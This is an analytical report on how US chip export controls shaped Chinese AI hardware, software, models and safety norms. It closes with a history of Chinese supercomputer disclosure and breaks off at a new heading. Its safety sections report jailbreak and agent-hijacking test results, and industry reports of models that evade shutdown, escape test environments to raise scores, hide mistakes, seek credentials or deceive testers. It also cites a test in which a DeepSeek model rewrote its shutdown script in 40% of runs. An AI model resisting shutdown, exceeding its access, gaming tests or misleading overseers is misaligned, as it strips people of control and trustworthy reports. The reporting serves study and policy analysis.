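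Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to a processor very quickly. Huawei stockpiled South Korean HBM before American controls covered it, and smugglers have supplied more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that its total output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

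The most original part of the Chinese hardware is the way Huawei connects its chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them waiting. Huawei joins hundreds of weaker chips with very fast optical links so that they work as one large computer. Liao, in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, describes this as turning each chip's weakness into a systems engineering problem. The resulting machines rival Nvidia's but use many more chips and much more electricity, which China has in abundance. Huawei also plans to stack circuits to fit more into the same area, but Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of this kind only in 2030.

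Smuggled chips fill part of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips that year. China also legally imported about a million H20s, each with about 15 percent of an H100's processing speed. If most of the smuggled chips were comparable to the H100, they added about as much total processing power as all of the H20s.

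The volume is so uncertain partly because buyers hide their identities by purchasing through companies in other countries. American officials are looking into Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips in deals worth $12 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of the chips may have gone to China.

### Programming software

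Nvidia's advantage comes from its software as well as its chips. CUDA, its programming platform, lets developers write programs for its chips and move those programs easily from one model of chip to the next. Most developers have written their AI programs for CUDA, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

Chinese companies have tried both strategies that Soviet computer designers tried. The chip designer Moore Threads makes a compatibility layer that runs CUDA programs on its own chips, as the Ryads ran IBM programs. Nvidia keeps updating CUDA, so Moore Threads has to keep catching up. Huawei built an alternative to CUDA, called CANN. MERICS reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips often crashed without recovering, and that a program written for one Ascend chip might need significant changes to run on the next. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead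 of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training.

There is little separation in frameworks, the ready-made tools that most developers use to build models instead of writing everything from scratch. The two leading frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from American companies, but they are open source, so export controls do not stop anyone from using them. Huawei has its own framework, MindSpore, but a search for it on Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei develops it, found 684 results, compared with more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei has also adapted both American frameworks to its chips and joined the foundation that runs PyTorch.

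Developers who use Huawei's chips therefore often combine Huawei's technology with software that originated abroad. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, runs on Ascend chips through an adapted version of vLLM, an open-source program that began at the University of California, Berkeley. The chip and CANN, at the bottom of this stack, are Huawei's own, but most of what a programmer sees above them is the same as what programmers in California use.

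### Data centres

China's data centres show that domestic hardware has advanced but is still small in scale. Analysts compare these centres in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they calculate this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure is crude because peak speed doesn't account for memory, software or the connections between chips, which are weak points of Chinese hardware.

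Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia. It runs on Huawei's 910B and 910C chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's figures are approximate because they are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Horinger's computers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for an actual H100 and its share of a server. Some of Horinger's chips may also contain the Taiwanese dies that Huawei obtained illegally.

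Developers find it easier to use domestic chips for running models than for training them. Inference, or running a finished model, can be split between small groups of chips, and a crash affects only a few users. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and one fault can halt all of them. In 2025, according to MERICS, DeepSeek considered the 910C inadequate for training. According to Tao, the analyst Chen Jing thinks Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks.

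Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, a large Chinese model no longer needs American chips at any stage, although the cost may be much higher. Other developers mix foreign and domestic chips. Alibaba, for instance, has found a way to train a single model on both.

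China has not always used its chips well. Media reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80 percent of them might be idle, while DeepSeek was apparently short of chips to serve its users. Many of the chips reported idle belonged to state-owned companies that ran their data centres badly. AI Frontiers suggests, on evidence it describes as weak, that the controls encouraged these companies to buy chips for political reasons.

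### Models and distillation

Chinese and American models share technical origins. Researchers in both countries build on the same published papers, and early Chinese models such as Baichuan and Yi used the architecture of Llama, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter) from the American company Meta. Chinese developers now release the strongest open-weight models, and their technical ideas have spread abroad.

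Chinese developers have also learned from closed American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Without distillation, the developer would have to buy these worked examples from experts or generate them with a great deal of computing power. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so anyone with an ordinary account can try it, though American developers forbid customers to build competing models this way.

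In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours stricter controls. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Chinese developers would have trained on some American models' outputs unintentionally, because the web pages in their training data contain a lot of text that those models wrote.

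Distillation makes a line of AI models less independent in two ways. The newer model takes on some of the older one's knowledge, style and mistakes, so the two probably share some blind spots. Its developer also comes to rely on having better models to learn from. If it loses access to them, it keeps what it has already gained but has to find another way to improve. However, distillation copies only behaviour. The Chinese model may have a quite different internal design, and its developer does not learn how the Americans trained theirs. Ryad computers were similar in this respect, because they ran IBM's programs on Soviet-engineered hardware.

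American companies and officials are now trying to stop distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers are suddenly losing access to methods they have long relied on. How their models fare now could show how much they depended on those methods, but the evidence will be hard to interpret. The limits on distillation and on rented chips arrived at almost the same time, so either could be the reason if Chinese models fall further behind.

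### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most detailed recent comparison is of hacking ability. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of a web browser that runs programs from websites. In the other, they tried to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

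| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser vulnerabilities exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them.

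The table shows a large gap in results, but the lag in time looks fairly short. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a similar simulated attack from start to finish. By July a Chinese model could sometimes complete one. The browser test suggests a longer lag, because Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, which the American models achieved about half the time. American developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap may have changed.

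Chinese models have done better on tests of general usefulness. In March 2025 five of them were in the top 20 of Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. That July AI Frontiers judged American and Chinese models fairly evenly matched on benchmarks. Models do well in such rankings by giving pleasant and helpful answers to ordinary questions, which a model can learn from distillation more easily than it can learn to do long, difficult tasks. Chinese experts also acknowledge a gap between the best American and Chinese models. Xiang said in November 2026 that it "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, but he thought China could match or beat the Americans at making practical AI cheap.

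### Did the controls cause the separation?

The case that chip controls produced a separate Chinese technology is strongest for Huawei. Until the sanctions, Huawei designed its chips and had TSMC make them, as Nvidia does. It moved production of its AI chips to SMIC because the sanctions cut it off from TSMC. The controls also gave other Chinese companies a reason to put up with Huawei's unreliable software, and these customers could help improve it. Chinese companies are still moving to domestic chips, and the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move.

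Others think that China was already pursuing self-reliance and that the controls made it harder to achieve. China set up the Big Fund eight years before the October 2022 controls, and Huawei was designing AI chips before the sanctions. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines, it would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. China would then have far more of its own chips than it does now, although it would make them on Dutch machines.

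Separating the controls on chips from the controls on chipmaking machines makes these accounts easier to reconcile. The chip controls increased demand for a separate Chinese technology by giving Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. The machine controls limited its supply, because China cannot make enough chips without the best machines. If Washington had blocked only the machines, most Chinese developers would probably still be using Nvidia's chips, unless Beijing had stopped them.

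Events since 2025 suggest that Beijing might well have tried to build a separate AI technology even without the controls. When Washington offered better chips, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, though the companies still bought $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter. By then the government wanted separation more than Chinese developers did. But its attitude had formed under several years of controls, and the United States had just banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months. This gave Beijing good reason not to rely on American chips, even when they were for sale.

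## Do Chinese AI developers follow different safety norms, and are the controls the cause?

Chinese AI developers follow different safety norms from American ones, but there is little direct evidence that the chip controls are the reason. "Safety norms" can mean the law, technical standards, what companies do, or how their models behave in tests. Chinese law is stricter than American law about what a chatbot may say. Chinese companies have published less about their models' dangerous abilities than the leading American companies have, and Chinese models have usually been easier to misuse. Some of these differences narrowed during 2026.

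### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chinese officials quickly drafted rules for similar services. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that an early draft required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". That would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they had trained their early models on websites that China censors.

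The final rules, in force since August 2023, were less strict about training data but kept the political limits on what a chatbot may say, such as the ban on calls to overthrow the state. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also cover discrimination and privacy. They don't apply to models a company keeps for research or internal use. Lawfare describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but focused on protecting the Communist Party's control of information.

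Other parts of the law deal less with severe dangers. China recently added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but it creates no new binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing group that studies AI safety and tests models. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for AI. As Yablonskaya (2026) summarises it in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a provider is liable for harm caused by its software only if the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care when their systems act more independently, which could give them a financial reason to control AI agents.

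None of these rules requires developers to check whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. American law also barely addressed this until January 2026, when California began requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

### Loss of control in Chinese standards

Chinese standards bodies have addressed severe dangers more than Chinese law has. The main document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a national standards committee, published in September under the internet regulator's guidance. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may advance faster than people can foresee or control. It calls for research into internationally agreed norms on catastrophic risks and says AI should stay under human control at all times.

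The framework lists fairly concrete risks, including models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, and that its developer cannot then repair every copy.

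The framework is not law, and it names innovation as the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, that the framework is guidance but regulators can use it as a yardstick when judging a company. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the previous version might preview future technical standards and possibly regulations.

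Some of that work has begun. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the committee has set up a working group on AI safety standards, and that in February 2026 CAICT, a state think tank, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. ChinAI reports that CAICT then invited companies to register their models for assessment, with certificates and published results.

Not all official bodies treat these dangers as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report in which a state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon in the think tank's view.

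### What the companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. About a year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In 2025, Anthropic found that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic argues for chip controls, and this finding supports its case.

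The main Chinese exception in 2025 was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published test results with the framework.

More Chinese companies took safety measures in 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the help that Moonshot's Kimi gives with cyberattacks.

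On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes in detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model with its competitors in each area and will test the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with downloaded weights.

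| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

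The policy's comparison with competitors is a weakness. If another company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into the lowest tier, however dangerous it is. DeepSeek could answer that its model would then add little danger, but if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins.

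The committee has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management and staff. It can invite outside experts, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article expresses doubt that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

American frameworks have some of the same faults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

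Better documentation did not prevent failures at American companies either. AI Governance Institute's *AI Governance Weekly* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents in which its models misbehaved, for example by hiding mistakes or seeking login credentials. It also reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken out of their test environments. No Chinese developer is known to have disclosed incidents as openly as OpenAI, so counting known incidents would make the American companies look worse than they are.

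American developers have also accepted some delay for safety. Yicai reports that OpenAI paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November 2026 to January 2027.

### How Chinese models behave in tests

Most of the published comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. It also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task, to see whether the agents would follow them.

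CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model with 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first asking directly and then using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also gave the model ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was malicious. The comparison models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, several versions of Anthropic's Opus, and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

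Three other tests came from different organisations. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), also covered the model's safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would let itself be shut down.

| Tester | Chinese model | Result | Comparison |
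|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak | American models: 8% |
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek's most secure model | Hijacked agents followed malicious instructions | 12 times as likely as American models |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time | None |
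| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten attack-writing tasks | More willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions, less willing than other Chinese ones |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | None for safeguards |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | A DeepSeek model | Tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs | 12% with the provider's filters on |

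These results suggest that Chinese models were much easier to misuse in 2025 and that at least one company has since improved. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. New attacks generated by an automated system took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but less time than against closed American ones. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers on cyberattacks and biology less detailed. DeepSeek's newer model shows no such progress, since a jailbreak written for its predecessor worked on it unchanged.

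The gap partly reflects how CAISI set up the comparison. In 2026 it tested the American models as the public gets them, with outer filters that catch dangerous requests, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with downloaded weights, but a less fair test of how careful the Chinese companies are, because their own online services may have filters too. In the shutdown test, filters cut the attempts by more than two-thirds, which gives an idea of how much they can affect results.

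Users can download an open-weight model and alter it so that it stops refusing requests, so even one that refuses well is not safe. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

Chinese models also differ on the subjects that matter most under Chinese law. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), CAISI found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. This is probably the clearest case of Chinese law changing how models behave.

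It is much harder to say which country's models are more likely to escape human control. Most of the tests measure whether a model helps a malicious user, and Concordia AI's shutdown figures compare a DeepSeek model only with itself. OpenAI's incidents show that American models also hide mistakes and seek unauthorized access. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

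### Did the differences begin before the controls?

The chip controls cannot have caused China's emphasis on political content. The government was censoring the internet long before the controls began in October 2022, and its chatbot rules extended that censorship to a new product.

Almost all the company practice and model behaviour that people now compare developed while the controls were in force, so there is no earlier period to examine. ChatGPT came out about eight weeks after the controls began. No American developer published a framework for catastrophic risks until Anthropic did in September 2023, so a Chinese developer without one in 2022 was no different from its American counterparts in that respect.

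Since then the controls have become stricter overall, though not steadily, while Chinese safety work has grown. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Most of the research groups are at universities, so their work may not reach the companies. The trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls were steadily reducing China's interest in safety, though it doesn't show that they helped.

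### Other explanations

Political priorities explain much of the difference in safety norms. A company that could lose its licence over a political answer, but faces no penalty for an answer about viruses, will spend more on preventing the political one. As this would predict, CAISI found DeepSeek's models restrictive about politics and lax about malware. The same reasoning suggests that Chinese companies could improve quickly if regulators asked them to.

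DeepSeek may already be responding to such pressure. Its policy uses tiers, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* notes that DeepSeek released an earlier document on its training data and its models' risks as Beijing was increasing its oversight of AI.

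The youth of Chinese companies is a weaker explanation, since Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic. Money seems to matter more than age. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that a large developer would spend about $25 million to replicate the work of two leading groups that test models for dangers. That is a tiny fraction of the tens of billions the post expects OpenAI to spend on training a model, but almost a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

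Chinese developers' distance from the frontier could also explain the timing of their precautions. A company whose model is weaker than others already on sale can argue that its model adds little danger, and DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy. Chinese developers began to take more precautions in 2026, as their models became able to carry out serious cyberattacks. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected tighter regulation because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing the gap with the frontier. If this explanation is right, the controls may have delayed Chinese precautions by holding back the models that would have needed them. That delay would do little harm as long as the models were in fact less dangerous.

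Open release explains part of the gap in test results, because downloaded models come without a provider's filters, but it may not explain all of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models in CAISI's 2025 test complied with only 5 to 12 percent of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. If those figures include gpt-oss, a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse harmful requests.

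The controls may have encouraged open release. Jamestown links China's support for open-weight models partly to the American bans on computing exports. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of users can publish its weights and let others run the model on their own hardware. But Chinese companies have other reasons, such as winning foreign customers who would not trust a Chinese online service. Meta also published the weights of its models, even though it could buy as many chips as it wanted.

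### Are Chinese developers too short of chips to be careful?

The controls seem unlikely to weaken safety in the most direct way, by leaving developers without enough computing power to test their models. Based on what people at AI companies told it, the blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that the full cost of safety testing, including staff and delays, is about 1 percent of the cost of training. A company that can get enough chips to train a large model can probably get the few more it needs to test it.

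The controls could more plausibly have weakened filters. Checking every question and answer with a second model takes extra computing power for as long as the service runs. DeepSeek has been short of chips to serve its users, so it has a reason to keep such checks light, but no public evidence shows that it has.

Z.ai's record also counts against the idea that the controls weaken safety norms. The Commerce Department put the company on its list of restricted firms in January 2025, so it has faced tighter limits than many of its Chinese competitors. Yet in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models and answered fewer sensitive questions about biology. Z.ai is only one company, though, and it may have had other reasons to be careful, such as its stock market listing in January 2026.

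### Have Chinese developers lost contact with foreign safety researchers?

China built its nuclear regulator with years of American help, and its AI companies have had nothing comparable. American developers do not let Chinese companies use their models, and secrecy and visa problems would make joint work on unreleased models difficult even without a chip embargo.

But ideas about AI safety still reach China. AI Frontiers says that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations build on other countries' best practices, and that the national framework draws on reports of misbehaving models. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. China also has a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*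 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says the association faces growing geopolitical tensions and domestic obstacles.

A lack of tacit knowledge could explain why a company tests badly, but it is a poor explanation for why a company publishes no test results, especially since a Chinese laboratory has published tests of its own.

### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Chinese officials criticise the chip controls mainly as an obstacle to development. The national framework lists foreign export controls among AI's safety risks because they could cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services, so it treats safety partly as security of supply. It attributes the misbehaviour of models to technical causes, such as insufficient safety training, and does not link it to the controls.

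In the same interview, Wen said the framework's new concern with AI agents arose because models had moved, since late 2025, from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Their mistakes could therefore now cause harm in the physical world. If Wen is right, Chinese norms are changing for much the same reason as American ones.

Chinese officials are more hostile when Americans suggest slowing down. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Xi said the same month that AI must stay under human control. The controls probably make Chinese officials more suspicious, since Amodei's company also wants to limit China's supply of chips. But Trump also denounced efforts to constrain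 AI, so governments can dislike the idea without being under an embargo.

CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba found China's registration system for AI services opaque, and warned that its exemptions for open-source models could be risky. The Chinese government could close this regulatory gap by itself.

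Even if China becomes more cautious, its motives will be hard to determine. A company that stopped publishing its best models would look the same whether it was worried about AI safety or wanted to stop know-how leaking abroad. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on a July 2026 speech by Xi, one contributor cannot tell which of these motives would be behind possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models.

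### What would show that the controls changed safety practice?

The best evidence would be internal records showing that a Chinese developer planned a safety test or a filter and dropped it because it lacked chips. Figures for the share of computing power each company uses for safety would also help, especially if the share fell after a new round of controls. No Chinese developer has published such figures.

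Comparisons with other countries could test the rival explanations. A French or South Korean developer of open-weight models can buy any chip it can afford but, like the Chinese companies, is behind the frontier. If its models are as easy to misuse as Chinese models of similar ability, then open release and distance from the frontier are probably enough to explain the gap. If they are much safer, then something specific to China contributes to the gap, though it could be Chinese politics rather than the controls.

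Comparing companies within China would come closer to isolating the effect of the controls, because they all face the same laws. The November 2026 rule on rented chips makes such a comparison possible, since it should affect developers that rent computing power abroad much more than those that rely on chips they already own. Testers could measure both groups' safeguards now and a year from now. If the renters' safeguards got worse, or improved more slowly than the other group's, that would be good evidence that the controls had changed safety practice.

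## What can outsiders see of Chinese AI?

Chinese supercomputers are the closest precedent, because American controls covered them more than seven years before covering AI chips. China also used to publish their speeds by entering them in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers that has come out twice a year since 1993. Operators run Linpack, a standard test that solves a huge set of equations, and submit the result. China took first place in 2010 with Tianhe-1A and again from 2013 to 2015 with Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors.

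In February 2015 the US government put the National University of Defense Technology, which built both machines, on its Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. It also listed the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin that housed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that it did so because the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Intel could no longer supply the chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, so the university designed its own. The upgraded machine was nearly twice as fast as the original and ranked fourth in June 2018.

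By then China had a faster computer. Sunway TaihuLight entered the TOP500 list in first place in June 2016, using processors designed and made in China (TOP500, 2016). It ran Linpack at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, almost three times Tianhe-2's speed. The 2015 ban can hardly have prompted the project, because sixteen months is too short a time to design a processor and build a machine with about 40,000 of them.

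### The machines that left the list

China then stopped submitting its largest machines. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the change to 2017, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates it to 2023. The dates probably differ because smaller Chinese computers stayed on the list after the largest stopped appearing. In 2022 China still had 173 entries, more than any other country.

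Outsiders used research papers and anonymous sources to piece together the missing information. Chinese scientists wanted credit for their work, and papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, the top award in scientific computing, report how fast a program ran. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) revealed that a new Sunway machine had reached 1.2 exaflops (1,200 petaflops) while simulating a quantum circuit. The program used less precise numbers than Linpack requires, so the figure could not be compared directly with those in the ranking. But *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cited an anonymous source who said that the same machine, known as OceanLight, had run Linpack at 1.05 exaflops in March 2021, more than a year before an American computer officially reached an exaflop.

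Estimates for another machine, Tianhe-3, were much shakier. The Next Platform, a trade publication, started from a rumour about the machine's speed and used two papers describing its likely processor to work out how many chips would match that speed. It calculated that about 160,000 would give a peak of 2.06 exaflops, which showed only that the rumour was possible. Chinese press reports had described Tianhe-3 as twice as fast as the upgraded Tianhe-2, which would be only about a tenth of that speed. The Next Platform put the discrepancy down to a translation error, and some of its readers thought the publication had confused two computers.

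Outsiders could therefore tell that China had built a certain class of machine, and roughly how. They were much less sure how many such machines there were or how large each one was.

### Did sanctions cause the silence?

A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that China's submissions to the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions with the United States. The Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* also quotes Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as warning that companies that excelled in the ranking risked being blacklisted. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, gave a similar explanation in 2023, after visiting Beijing. He said in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that holding first place might lead Washington to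 restrict more technology.

The timing fits this explanation fairly well. In June 2019 the United States blacklisted two more developers, after naming them and the defence university as the leaders of China's work on exaflop machines. It added seven more organisations in April 2021, a month after OceanLight's reported test. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese entries in the TOP500 to institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood (2026) writes in *ISC'26 recap* that the ranking has become a "hitlist".

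Lin's matches are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the same institutions might have ended up on the Entity List even if nobody in Washington had read the ranking. The biggest computers are also the ones weapons designers are most likely to want, and the American notices cite nuclear and military work. China also submitted TaihuLight after the first blacklisting, so sanctions alone did not end its submissions. One difference in 2021 was that the listings also covered chip designers, not just computer centres. A designer has more to lose from publicity because it may depend on foreign factories and software.

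China's return to the ranking supports this idea. In June 2026 LineShine took first place at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and it kept that place in November. The machine belongs to the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, which the United States blacklisted in 2021. Its processors, network and operating system are Chinese, though the processors use an instruction set from Britain's Arm. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* points out that Washington could not retaliate by cutting off Western parts, because the machine has none.

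LineShine's designers were still careful about what they disclosed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the machine's speed on several tests, its power consumption and its cabinet layout, but not the processor's manufacturer or manufacturing process. A manufacturer that still buys foreign equipment would be an obvious target for new sanctions. Outsiders have gone back to inferring such details. Lockwood, for example, noticed that the size and speed of the machine's memory matched an older standard that the Chinese company CXMT may have started shipping in 2025.

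Sanctions were probably the main reason for the silence, but Chinese officials decided how to respond to them. Dongarra was told in China that LineShine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. Lockwood heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission, and wonders who but the government could have paid for such a machine. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls are useless. If he is right, outsiders should expect China to publish work that makes the controls look ineffective and to say less about projects that the controls have held back.

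### Counting chips

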